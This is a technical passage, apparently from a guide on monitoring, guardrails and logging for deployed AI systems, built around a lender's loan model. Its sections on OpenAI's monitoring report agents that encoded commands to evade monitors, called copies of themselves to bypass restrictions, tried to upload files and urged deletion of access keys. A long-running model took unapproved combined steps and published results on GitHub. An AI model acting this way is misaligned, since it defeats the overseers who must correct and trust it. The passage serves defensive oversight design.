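A pass rate of 84% therefore means that 90% of the answers are right. If only 80% were right, the pass rate would be 78%, so a ten-point drop in correct answers would show up as a six-point drop in the pass rate.

The denominator, 0.6, measures how well the grader tells right from wrong. When it is near zero, the correction becomes unreliable. In a biology test described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), several correction methods ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence because the grader could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones. A grader may also be better at judging one model than another, so the lender should collect new labels when its provider releases a new version of the model.

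Sheahan compared graders' ratings of how serious each problem was, from 0 to 7, with human experts' ratings. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of the older model o3, and o3's were closer than o1's. GPT-5 was also best at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms. But the test set was designed to have a higher proportion of bad conversations than ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the graders' flags would be wrong in live use.

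### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 10 of the lender's 10,000 daily recommendations are seriously wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also falsely flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine wrong recommendations and about 100 sound ones, so only about one in 12 alerts would be right. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be correct about 92% of the time but would miss all nine errors the monitor had found.

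Most monitors give each case a score, so the lender can choose how high a score has to be to raise an alert. The other two thresholds in this table are invented to show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Sound cases flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are right | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 509 | 2% | 85 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% | 18 hours |
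| High | 70% | 0.1% | 17 | 41% | 3 hours |

With the high threshold, one person could review every alert carefully, but the monitor would miss three serious errors a day. The low threshold would require about ten full-time reviewers, who would see 50 false alerts for every real one. Singh warns that engineers start to ignore or switch off alarms that are usually false. The middle threshold is better than the high one only if reviewers still recognise the nine real errors among the 100 false alerts. The lender can test whether they do by planting errors.

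A second check can reduce false alerts. If it confirms 90% of the real errors and only 10% of the false alerts, reviewers get 18 cases a day, eight of which are real errors. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second check uses the same model and the same evidence, it will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Tracking the daily number of alerts can also reveal a fault, even if reviewers have time for only a few cases. If the monitor can recognise declines based on the retired policy, the 60 extra wrong declines on Tuesday would raise the total from 109 to about 162, a jump of about five standard deviations. Roughly four in ten alerts would then be correct. However, if the lender graded only a tenth of its decisions, it would catch about one serious error on a normal day instead of nine.

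False alerts also make it hard to estimate how many errors there are. The correction for a grader's mistakes subtracts the false-flag rate from the overall flag rate, here 1% from 1.09%. If the false-flag rate estimated from the underwriters' labels were 1.1%, the estimated number of errors would be negative. Labelling random recommendations also reveals little about missed errors, because 1,000 of them contain about one serious mistake. Planted errors help here too, but the lender needs many of them, because a monitor that catches 45 out of 50 could have a true detection rate from about 79% to 96%.

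### What practitioners told NIST

The report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), documents how little agreement there is on such choices. They drafted their categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held workshops with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a wider consortium. They then extended the review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by topic. The result was six categories of monitoring:

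| Category | Question | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Recommendations follow the policy in force |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Model calls finish on time |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Underwriters can see why the model recommends a decline |
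| Security | Is it safe from attacks and misuse? | Hidden text in a bank statement cannot change the result |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | The lender keeps its logs for the required period |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Self-employed people can still get credit across the market |

Logging is difficult mainly because systems spread their records across many machines and services. The lender has this problem on a small scale because separate systems handle its search, model calls and letters. When there are many agents, communication delays also make it impossible to record all their states at the same instant. Employers have no record of some AI use because staff use personal accounts even when they have approved tools.

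Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may indicate too little research. Participants wanted to know more about who uses a system, what they intend and how their behaviour changes over time. They also thought organisations made too little use of the usage data they already collect. The lender, for example, might record that an underwriter had application 4417 open for 51 seconds but never check whether review times were falling.

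These findings come from expert opinions and published work, and they don't measure how common each problem is. The literature review also ended in June 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their monitoring.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of its most capable models and received everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and written reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the company sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That is fast for an investigation but too slow to stop a single harmful command. Stopping one requires a monitor that can pause the agent.

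The monitor detected agents encoding commands to get around monitoring, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process had sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent began replying with instructions apparently meant to manipulate the sender, including one to delete its access keys. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or of agents scheming against the company.

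The coverage figure does not show how much misbehaviour the monitor detects. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from custom and local setups, which may carry different risks from ordinary traffic. OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, and more. A critic pointed out that this was an easy test, because employees would not have reported an attack designed to escape notice. An OpenAI researcher replied that the agents would first have to plan such an attack, which would probably show in their reasoning, and that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a high priority.

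Another objection was that the company was using its latest model to monitor itself. If the model were scheming, it might not report misbehaviour by other copies of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that the company had to look for signs of collusion. However, the misbehaviour seen so far came mostly from an excessive focus on completing the task, or appearing to, so the most capable monitor seemed the best choice. Several monitors, including older models, also checked each run. This helps if the older models detect different problems, but models from one company may miss the same problems because of how it trains them.

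*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) later reported several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a newer, layered system. It starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. It also includes a human response.

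### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

Anthropic's two accounts of faults in Claude show how monitoring can fail even when a company runs regular evaluations and has many users who complain. Each account covers three separate problems:

| Fault | Period | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; main fix on 4 September | Worse answers, often several in a row |
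| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers |
| Compiler bug in choosing tokens | From late August 2025; fixes on 4 and 12 September | Occasional odd word choices |
| Lower default for reasoning | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Less capable coding help |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
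| Instruction to write shorter texts | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Lower coding quality |

In 2025, some requests to Claude were sent to the wrong servers, and averages hid much of the damage. Suppose 10% of answers are normally poor, and 30% of answers from the wrong servers are poor. If 0.8% of requests went to those servers, the overall share of poor answers would rise only to 10.16%. But a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Breaking the results down by server type would have shown the difference in quality more clearly.

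Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow detection. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a final score could look normal. The three bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not connect them with that day's routine change to load balancing. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems.

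The complaints had reached the press by 14 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*), nine days before Anthropic gave its explanation. The company had started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because the server could no longer reuse text it had already processed. An analyst who tracked the share of reused tokens by software version might therefore have noticed the bug without judging the quality of any answer.

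The instruction to write shorter texts had passed weeks of internal testing. Later, in a broader set of evaluations, it lowered performance by 3% on one of them. Such a drop is hard to detect in a small test. If about 70% of tasks normally succeed, a fall of three percentage points reaches three standard deviations only when each version is tested on about 4,200 independent tasks. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

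The lender could also test its live system every hour with fictional applications that have known answers. One could be from a self-employed applicant with 14 months of trading who met every other condition. Seeing that application wrongly declined on Tuesday morning could have alerted the lender to the retired policy before the electrician applied, but only if somebody had thought to add that case when the rule changed.

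## Intervening before an output takes effect

An hourly test could have warned the lender on Tuesday morning, but someone would still have had to stop the electrician's letter. A guardrail can stop it automatically. The letter went out more than six hours after the model's recommendation, which was enough time for almost any check. There is much less time to check an agent's decision to make a payment or delete a file.

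### Four places for a check

| Place | Information available | Added delay | Usual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Request, retrieved passages and tool results, before the model receives them | The model can't start until the check ends | Block, remove a passage, add a warning, hold for a person |
| Output as it streams | The conversation and the answer so far | Little, if the check keeps pace with the model | Cut the answer off, hand it to another model for a closer look |
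| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and often the user's messages | Milliseconds for fixed rules, seconds for a model, minutes for a person | Allow, block, hold for a person |
| Whole run | Every step so far | None until it pauses the run, if it works in parallel | Pause, alert the user |

For application 4417, an input check could have compared the retrieved passages with the list of policies in force. A check on the output or on the call to the mailing system would have needed its own copy of the current policy to detect the fault. Monitoring the whole run would have added little, because the run had only one model call.

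An input check can flag suspicious content without blocking it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans files, web pages and tool results for planted instructions before the agent receives them. If something looks suspicious, the probe passes it on with a warning, so a false alarm does little damage.

Output checks must handle answers that appear word by word. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) that assesses the user's prompt and then evaluates the answer in small batches of tokens as the model produces them. The user may have read the beginning of an answer before the classifier stops it. The lender can avoid this because its software waits for the complete answer before displaying anything.

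Fixed rules run much faster than models. In *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gate for tool calls, checking an agent's permission level took about 1 microsecond and searching the arguments for known attack patterns took 7.5 microseconds. However, a fixed rule can't detect whether a letter is misleading. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model extracts facts from the proposed action and a fixed rule decides whether to allow it. The lender could use a model to extract the reason from each decline letter and a rule to compare that reason with the current policy. The model could still misread a letter, but it couldn't approve one by itself.

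### The computing cost of checking all traffic

Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude's traffic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The current one adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

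Much of the saving comes from using the expensive check only where a cheap one has raised a suspicion. In an intermediate design, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of exchanges to a classifier that cost three times as much. The average cost per exchange, with the larger classifier's cost set to 1, was therefore

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43.

In the current design, the check that needs little compute is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while answering. Only whoever runs the model can access those numbers, so a lender that uses the model through an API can't build such a probe itself.

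Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier assessed live traffic without blocking any of it. The lender could run a new check this way for a month and count how many sound applications it would have held.

It can cost more to monitor agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring system for OpenAI's riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the lender monitored only the agents that can move money, and they accounted for a tenth of its computing costs, a 20% increase for those agents would raise its total computing bill by 2%.

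### Aegis, a gate for tool calls

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis compares all the text in a call's arguments with 22 patterns of known attacks in seven categories, such as attempts to read password files. It then applies the organisation's own rules, which might forbid any command that changes a database. Aegis blocks calls that break a rule, holds other high-risk calls for a person to review, and allows the rest. During a hold, the agent can't run tools or call the model, and Aegis checks for the reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes.

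In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. It also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues measured these delays on a local installation, and a gate on a distant server would add a longer delay.

The perfect score is weak evidence about real attacks. Yuan and colleagues derived the 48 attacks from documented techniques instead of sampling them at random, and they acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. Even with a random sample, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have a 5% chance of stopping all 48. Aegis also can't stop calls that an agent makes outside the software Aegis monitors. Nian and colleagues, some of whom built Aegis, say that independent replication would strengthen the evidence.

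The false-block rate is uncertain too. Six errors in 500 calls are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%. All six blocked calls were ordinary database queries that used "OR" to combine conditions, a pattern that resembles a known attack. An agent's false-block rate could therefore depend heavily on how often it writes such queries. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools.

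None of this would have helped the electrician, because a call to post a correctly formatted decline letter matches none of the attack patterns. To stop the letter, the lender would have had to write its own rule about retired policies.

### How false blocks add up over a long run

A small error rate per call can become a large one per run, just as running many drift tests makes a false alarm likely. If each harmless call has a probability p of a false block, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in n calls is

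1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a gate wrongly blocks 1.2% of harmless calls, a run of 100 harmless calls has a 70% chance (1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰) of at least one false block. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance is 33%. To keep the chance below 5%, the gate could wrongly block only about one harmless call in 2,000.

Errors are rarely fully independent, as the six database queries show. If they cluster in certain kinds of task, they affect fewer runs but interrupt those runs repeatedly. A lender should therefore measure both rates directly. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports both the share of harmless calls flagged and the share of harmless tasks with at least one block.

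Tools are hard to compare when some report error rates per run and others per call. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, a check that stopped 94.3% of successful attacks on two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. It therefore wrongly stopped 4.9% of harmless runs. If errors are independent, a gate that wrongly stops 1.2% of calls would interrupt more runs than that, about 11% of those with ten calls.

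The harm from a false block also depends on what happens next. If every false block ended the run, few long tasks would finish. Anthropic instead gives the agent the reason for the block so it can try a safer approach, and a false block usually leads to just one retry. OpenAI does something similar with Codex, its coding agent, and reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after a denial in more than half of cases.

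Retries also let an agent keep pursuing something it shouldn't do. Claude Code therefore stops the agent and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it ends the process. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, three independent errors in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so three denials almost certainly have a common cause. The agent may keep overstepping, or the check may keep misjudging the same harmless task.

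### Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code

Since users approve nearly every permission request, Anthropic introduced an auto mode in 2026 in which a classifier decides instead. Claude Code lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits. The classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reasons about the action before deciding again.

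Anthropic tested both steps on real tool calls by its staff, on real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning step reduced false blocks from about 850 to 40 but more than doubled the share of unauthorised actions missed. The miss rate is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

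The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier, and the tool results, which could contain planted instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer for Codex also receives tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives the reviewer more evidence about where a request came from, but also more text that could mislead it.

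Anthropic published further results in August 2026. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands in the study where human testers refused 13.6% of them. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

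A separate test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 253 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the others. Some of the misses were actions that Claude Code never sends to the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unpermitted actions it did check. The test used an earlier version of auto mode than the August study. The results also differ because the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, whereas in this test the classifier had to work out what a vague request permitted. A lender whose underwriters give agents vague instructions should expect results closer to these and test the check on its own tasks.

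Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. A lender that followed the manager's practice would hold every letter to an applicant for a person to approve. About 10% of sessions analysed by a team at Gusto included a denial, but that figure doesn't show how many denials were correct.

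### Why OpenAI added a monitor for whole runs

A check that reviews each action separately can approve every step of a run that goes wrong as a whole. Suppose a lender's AI agent looks up an applicant's business in a public register, then the owner's other companies, then the owner's relatives. Each lookup is permitted, but together they produce a profile of the owner's family that the lender has no reason to compile.

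OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Many existing safeguards checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking users to approve sensitive ones. During limited internal use, the model took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It also persisted where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and trained it to remember instructions better over long runs.

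OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the run as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can examine the steps and let the model continue if the alarm was false. Pausing is useful because a run may contain hours of good work that a hard stop would waste.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the cases they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI did not report a detection rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in a replay. OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing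 unnecessary interruptions.

Reading a whole run repeatedly can take a lot of computation. If an agent takes 200 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything after each step would process about 10 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the run. Rereading after every 20 steps would reduce this to 550,000 tokens, but the agent could take up to 19 more steps after a harmful one before the monitor checked it. Reusing earlier calculations can also reduce the computation. The lender would still need a check on each payment before it goes through, because a monitor that reads the run later can't stop the transfer.

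### When the check itself fails

A check can time out, crash or return an answer that the software can't read. A system fails open if it then lets the action proceed, and fails closed if it stops the action. When Aegis can't read all of a call's arguments, it treats the call as suspicious. Daniel Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), a blog post about Codex, reports that Codex's automatic reviewer fails closed, so an action does not run if its review times out.

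A system that fails open lets outputs through when the check on them stops working. This keeps the service running but removes the protection when something has gone wrong, and an attacker who could overload the check would get past it. If the system fails closed and blocks outputs instead, the same attacker could halt the service. The better choice depends on whether letting a bad output through or blocking a good one would do more damage. A hospital that used a model to alert nurses to deteriorating patients would probably want alerts to go out even if the check on their wording had crashed.

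When a check can't run, a lender's software has to hold the application. If it declined the application instead, the electrician could lose the van because of a network fault. At the lender's average rate, a two-hour outage would leave about 830 applications waiting, and the software could check them automatically once the service recovered. Since the letters go out in the afternoon, a morning outage might not delay any of them.

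The lender can also choose a different rule for each action. During an outage, an agent could still look up a business in a public register and leave a gap marker in the log, but a $20,000 transfer should wait until the outage ends.

### Slower checks for irreversible actions

How long a check may take depends on what the lender loses if the action is wrong and can't be undone. Suppose one in 1,000 transfers of $20,000 is wrong. A fast rule catches 80% of these, and a slower review catches 95% but costs $1 more per transfer. If the money is unrecoverable, the slower review saves an average of

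0.15 × 0.001 × $20,000 = $3

per transfer, which justifies its cost. If the lender could usually recover 90% of the money, the saving would be only 30 cents, and the fast rule would be the better choice.

Some actions look reversible but are not. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to post its results for a public programming contest only to the company's internal chat, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

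A system can also delay an output's effect to allow time for a slower check. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which software held an agent's external actions in a staging buffer until they were validated, which reduced irreversible mistakes. The lender's afternoon mailing already works like a buffer. The agent can prepare a letter in seconds and continue with other applications, and the check can run until 15:30.

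### What an intervention has to log

Suppose the lender had installed the check for retired policies, and it had held application 4417. An invented record of this could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Input, before the model call |
| Rule and version | Retired-policy check, version 2; policy list of Tuesday, 06:00 |
| Evidence | Passage 71ad… from policy version 6; version 7 in force |
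| Status of the check | Completed |
| Response | Held for a person |
| Delay | Check 3 milliseconds; hold 41 minutes |
| Later change | Released by underwriter 12 at 09:55, with the current passage |

The rule's version matters because a change to a check can do as much damage as a change to a model. Daniel Vaughan (2026) reports that an update to the Codex reviewer's instructions on 9 July 2026 made the reviewer treat routine work, such as saving code to a private repository, as a data leak. OpenAI reverted the update. If every record included the rule's version, a lender could find all the applications that a faulty rule had held and release them together. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that authorised a tool call and a hash of the context behind the decision.

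The evidence has to be specific enough for someone to repeat the check. The record in *Governed MCP* includes the layer that made the decision but only a hash of the tool's arguments, so the lender would have to store the arguments elsewhere.

A separate status field distinguishes a refusal from a failed check. According to Daniel Vaughan's *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), Codex users could not tell timeouts from refusals in the interface until a fix in April 2026. A user who mistakes a timeout for a refusal may abandon a harmless action that would have passed on a second try.

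The delay needs two figures, one for the check and one for the hold, because they can differ enormously. In one sample record from Yuan and colleagues, Aegis took 7.1 milliseconds to put a command on hold for human review. That figure excludes the review itself, which could take up to five minutes.

Recording reversals lets the lender estimate how often each rule is wrong. If underwriters released 30 of 100 held applications unchanged, at least some of those holds were probably unnecessary. The count would exclude applicants who withdrew while waiting and agents that found another way to proceed after being wrongly blocked. As with underwriters' acceptances, the lender also has to log what the check allowed and have someone review a sample.

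## The cost of logging every consequential decision

A lender that logs every input, review and guardrail check must pay for storage, and its staff must maintain the records and read some of them. Operators of large services often cut these costs by keeping full records for only a sample of requests. According to *Enabling Multi-Dimensional Distributed Trace Comparison with Contrast* (2026), production systems typically trace only a small share of requests.

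### Sampling before or after a request

In head sampling, software decides at the start of a request whether to record it. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool, keeps one request in 1,000 by default, and that some live services keep one in 100,000. Skipped requests add almost no overhead, but the software has to choose before the outcome of any request is known. For application 4417, it would choose before the search had fetched the retired passage.

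In tail sampling, software records every request and decides afterwards which records to keep. It can keep the records of all requests that failed or ran slowly. However, the lender still has to create and send every record, so tail sampling saves only on storage. Application 4417 finished every step on time and without an error, so a sampler that selects for errors and delays would not pick out its record.

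A tail sampler also needs a rule for when a request is over. According to Zhang, Xie and colleagues, it typically waits only 10 seconds for a trace's data. The underwriter opened application 4417 five minutes after the model answered. A sampler with a 10-second wait would have kept or discarded the trace before the review began, so an override could not affect whether the trace was kept.

With either method, the software should keep or drop whole traces, because a trace with missing spans is hard to interpret. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google's tracing system does this. Dapper converts each trace's identifier into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the trace if the number is below the chosen rate. All spans of a request share the identifier, so Dapper keeps or drops them together.

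### What a 1% sample misses

If software keeps each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of recording at least one of k faulty cases is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Sampling rate | 1 faulty case | 10 faulty cases | 60 faulty cases | 300 faulty cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

A 1% sample misses all ten faulty cases about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The retired passage caused about 60 extra declines on Tuesday, so the lender would have a 45% chance of having at least one of them on file that evening. It would have only a 1% chance of having the electrician's record, however many other people the fault affected.

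A sample is enough to answer questions about common events. Suppose 10% of the model's stated reasons are unclear. A 1% sample gives the lender about 3,000 records a month, which lets it estimate that share with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

Trends in small groups take longer to detect in a sample. A 1% sample contains about four self-employed applicants a day. The lender would need 84 of them, or three weeks of data, before a rise in their decline rate from 30% to 45% reached three standard deviations. With complete records, one day is enough. The lender can avoid the delay by counting all decisions and declines in each group before it discards any records, since a counter takes only a few bytes.

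If the lender samples different kinds of decision at different rates, it also has to log the rates. Suppose it keeps all 3,000 daily declines and a tenth of the 7,000 approvals. Declines then make up 81% of the log, and an analyst has to count each approval ten times to recover the true decline rate of 30%. Dapper stores the sampling probability with each trace so that analysts can make this kind of correction.

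Sampling fails for individual complaints and for rare harms. If a system handles 10,000 applications a day and one in 10,000 ends in a serious error, a 1% sample will include such a case about once every 100 days.

### Storage for 10,000 decisions a day

The lender may not need to sample. The prompt for application 4417 had 2,310 tokens. If an average record has 6,500, to allow for longer applications, rejected search results, the answer and the review, then at about 4 bytes per token the lender would store 26 KB per decision, 260 MB a day and about 95 GB a year. Dapper's spans averaged 426 bytes without the content of requests. At that size, the lender's 60,000 daily spans would add only 26 MB a day.

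*Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of storing traces at the Chinese technology company Alibaba using a price of $0.50 per gibibyte (about 1.07 GB) a month. At that price, the lender would pay about $44 a month to keep a year of records. Even ten times that would be a small expense for a company that approves 7,000 loans a day.

The lender can also keep recent records in an indexed database for quick searches and move older ones to a cheaper archive that takes longer to read. The index can take up a lot of space, though. The index for Google's Dapper was only 26% smaller than the traces, and Google stopped keeping a separate index of traces by machine because too few engineers used it.

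The lender could index only the application number, the date, and the hashes of the configuration and passages, and keep that index searchable after the full texts move to the archive. Four months later, an investigator could still find application 4417 by its number and the other affected applicants by the hash 71ad….

### Agents that save their whole history at every step

Agents can produce far more data. An agent that keeps its complete history includes it in every request to the model, as *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) explains, so the prompt grows at each step. Suppose each step adds d bytes and the log stores every prompt whole. The first prompt takes d bytes, the second 2d and the last nd, so n steps take

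d + 2d + … + nd = d·n(n + 1)/2.

If the log stores only what each step adds, its total size is d·n, where d is the amount of data added per step and n is the number of steps. For 100 steps of 2 KB, that is 200 KB, compared with 10.1 MB if the log stores all the accumulated data again at every step.

The table below gives the lender's monthly costs after a year of 10,000 applications a day. The third column uses the price from Huang and colleagues. The last three columns instead assume a vendor that charges separately for each service, at $0.50 per gigabyte taken in, $2 per million entries indexed and $0.02 per gigabyte archived per month. They also assume one entry per agent step.

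| Record | Data per year | Storage at $0.50 per gibibyte | Intake | Indexing | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 95 GB | $44 | $4 | $4 | $2 |
| Agent, additions only | 730 GB | $340 | $30 | $61 | $15 |
| Agent, every prompt whole | 36.9 TB | $17,200 | $1,540 | $61 | $740 |

Storing only the additions cuts the agent's storage bill by 98%. The lender should remove the copies before it sends the data, because a vendor that charges for intake will charge for each copy. Indexing then becomes the largest of the three charges, since it depends on the number of entries, not their length.

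Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, measured this kind of growth by having agents read the same 2 KB file up to 200 times. In three frameworks that save the full history at every step, storage grew roughly as n to a power between 1.74 and 1.95. The formula approaches n² for long runs. After 200 readings, the LangGraph framework had left 323 MB on disk. The formula gives only 40 MB for the file's text, so LangGraph must have stored other data or saved several copies per step.

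An investigator doesn't need all these copies. On a set of document-reading tasks, LangGraph kept 5.10 MB per task and OpenAI's Agents SDK kept 0.33 MB. Yu and colleagues could rebuild the conversation exactly from either. Storing each repeated text once, under its hash, shrank the data by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 across seven frameworks. But most of the frameworks did not save the system prompt, so the lender would have to log it separately.

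Typical runs are a poor guide to total storage. In a live system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 KB of data, but a tenth of tasks left about 81 MB or more. A lender that planned its storage around the median task would buy far too little.

Logs of agents that operate a computer screen need even more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots of a thousand transfers take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the transfer records alone. The lender can't take a screenshot later if the screen has changed, but it could save space by keeping only the relevant part of each image or the changes from one image to the next.

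### How very large services reduce their traces

Companies with much more traffic have a stronger reason to sample. Huang and colleagues report that one tracing system at Alibaba generated 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes (about 21 to 23 million gigabytes) of traces a day in early 2024.

Tracing can also slow a service down. When Google's Dapper traced every request to a web search cluster, average response time rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 raised response time by 2.1%, which was within the measurement error, and tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. Sigelman and colleagues found the lower rate adequate for busy services because any notable pattern would occur thousands of times. An engineer looking for slow code can rely on such a sample, but a loan applicant needs a record of one particular decision, which the sample would probably omit.

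They also concluded that services with only dozens of requests a second could trace every request without excessive overhead. The lender receives far fewer. For services in between, Google was introducing adaptive sampling, which aims for a fixed number of traces per second and therefore traces a larger share of requests when traffic is light.

Hindsight, the system that Zhang, Xie and colleagues built, uses retroactive sampling. Each machine records every request in its own memory, but sends the data to central storage only if a trigger detects a symptom such as an error or a long delay. The machines that handled the request then send their parts of the trace. In a test with 93 linked services, the researchers marked 1% of requests as the cases worth keeping and compared four methods:

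| Method | Marked cases recorded in full | Loss of peak throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Little or none |
| Tail sampling, without waiting for the log | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second; 28% at 3,000 | 14% |
| Tail sampling, waiting for the log | About 47 of 60 a second at 6,000 requests a second | 42% |
| Hindsight | 99–100% | Less than 3.5% |

Hindsight's weakness is that new data soon overwrites the old. With the default 1 GB of memory per machine, a trigger must fire within about a minute. The lender produces much less data, so 1 GB would hold about 38,000 of its 26 KB records, or almost four days' worth. An alarm on Tuesday evening's decline rate would come in time to save the electrician's record, but a complaint four months later would come too late.

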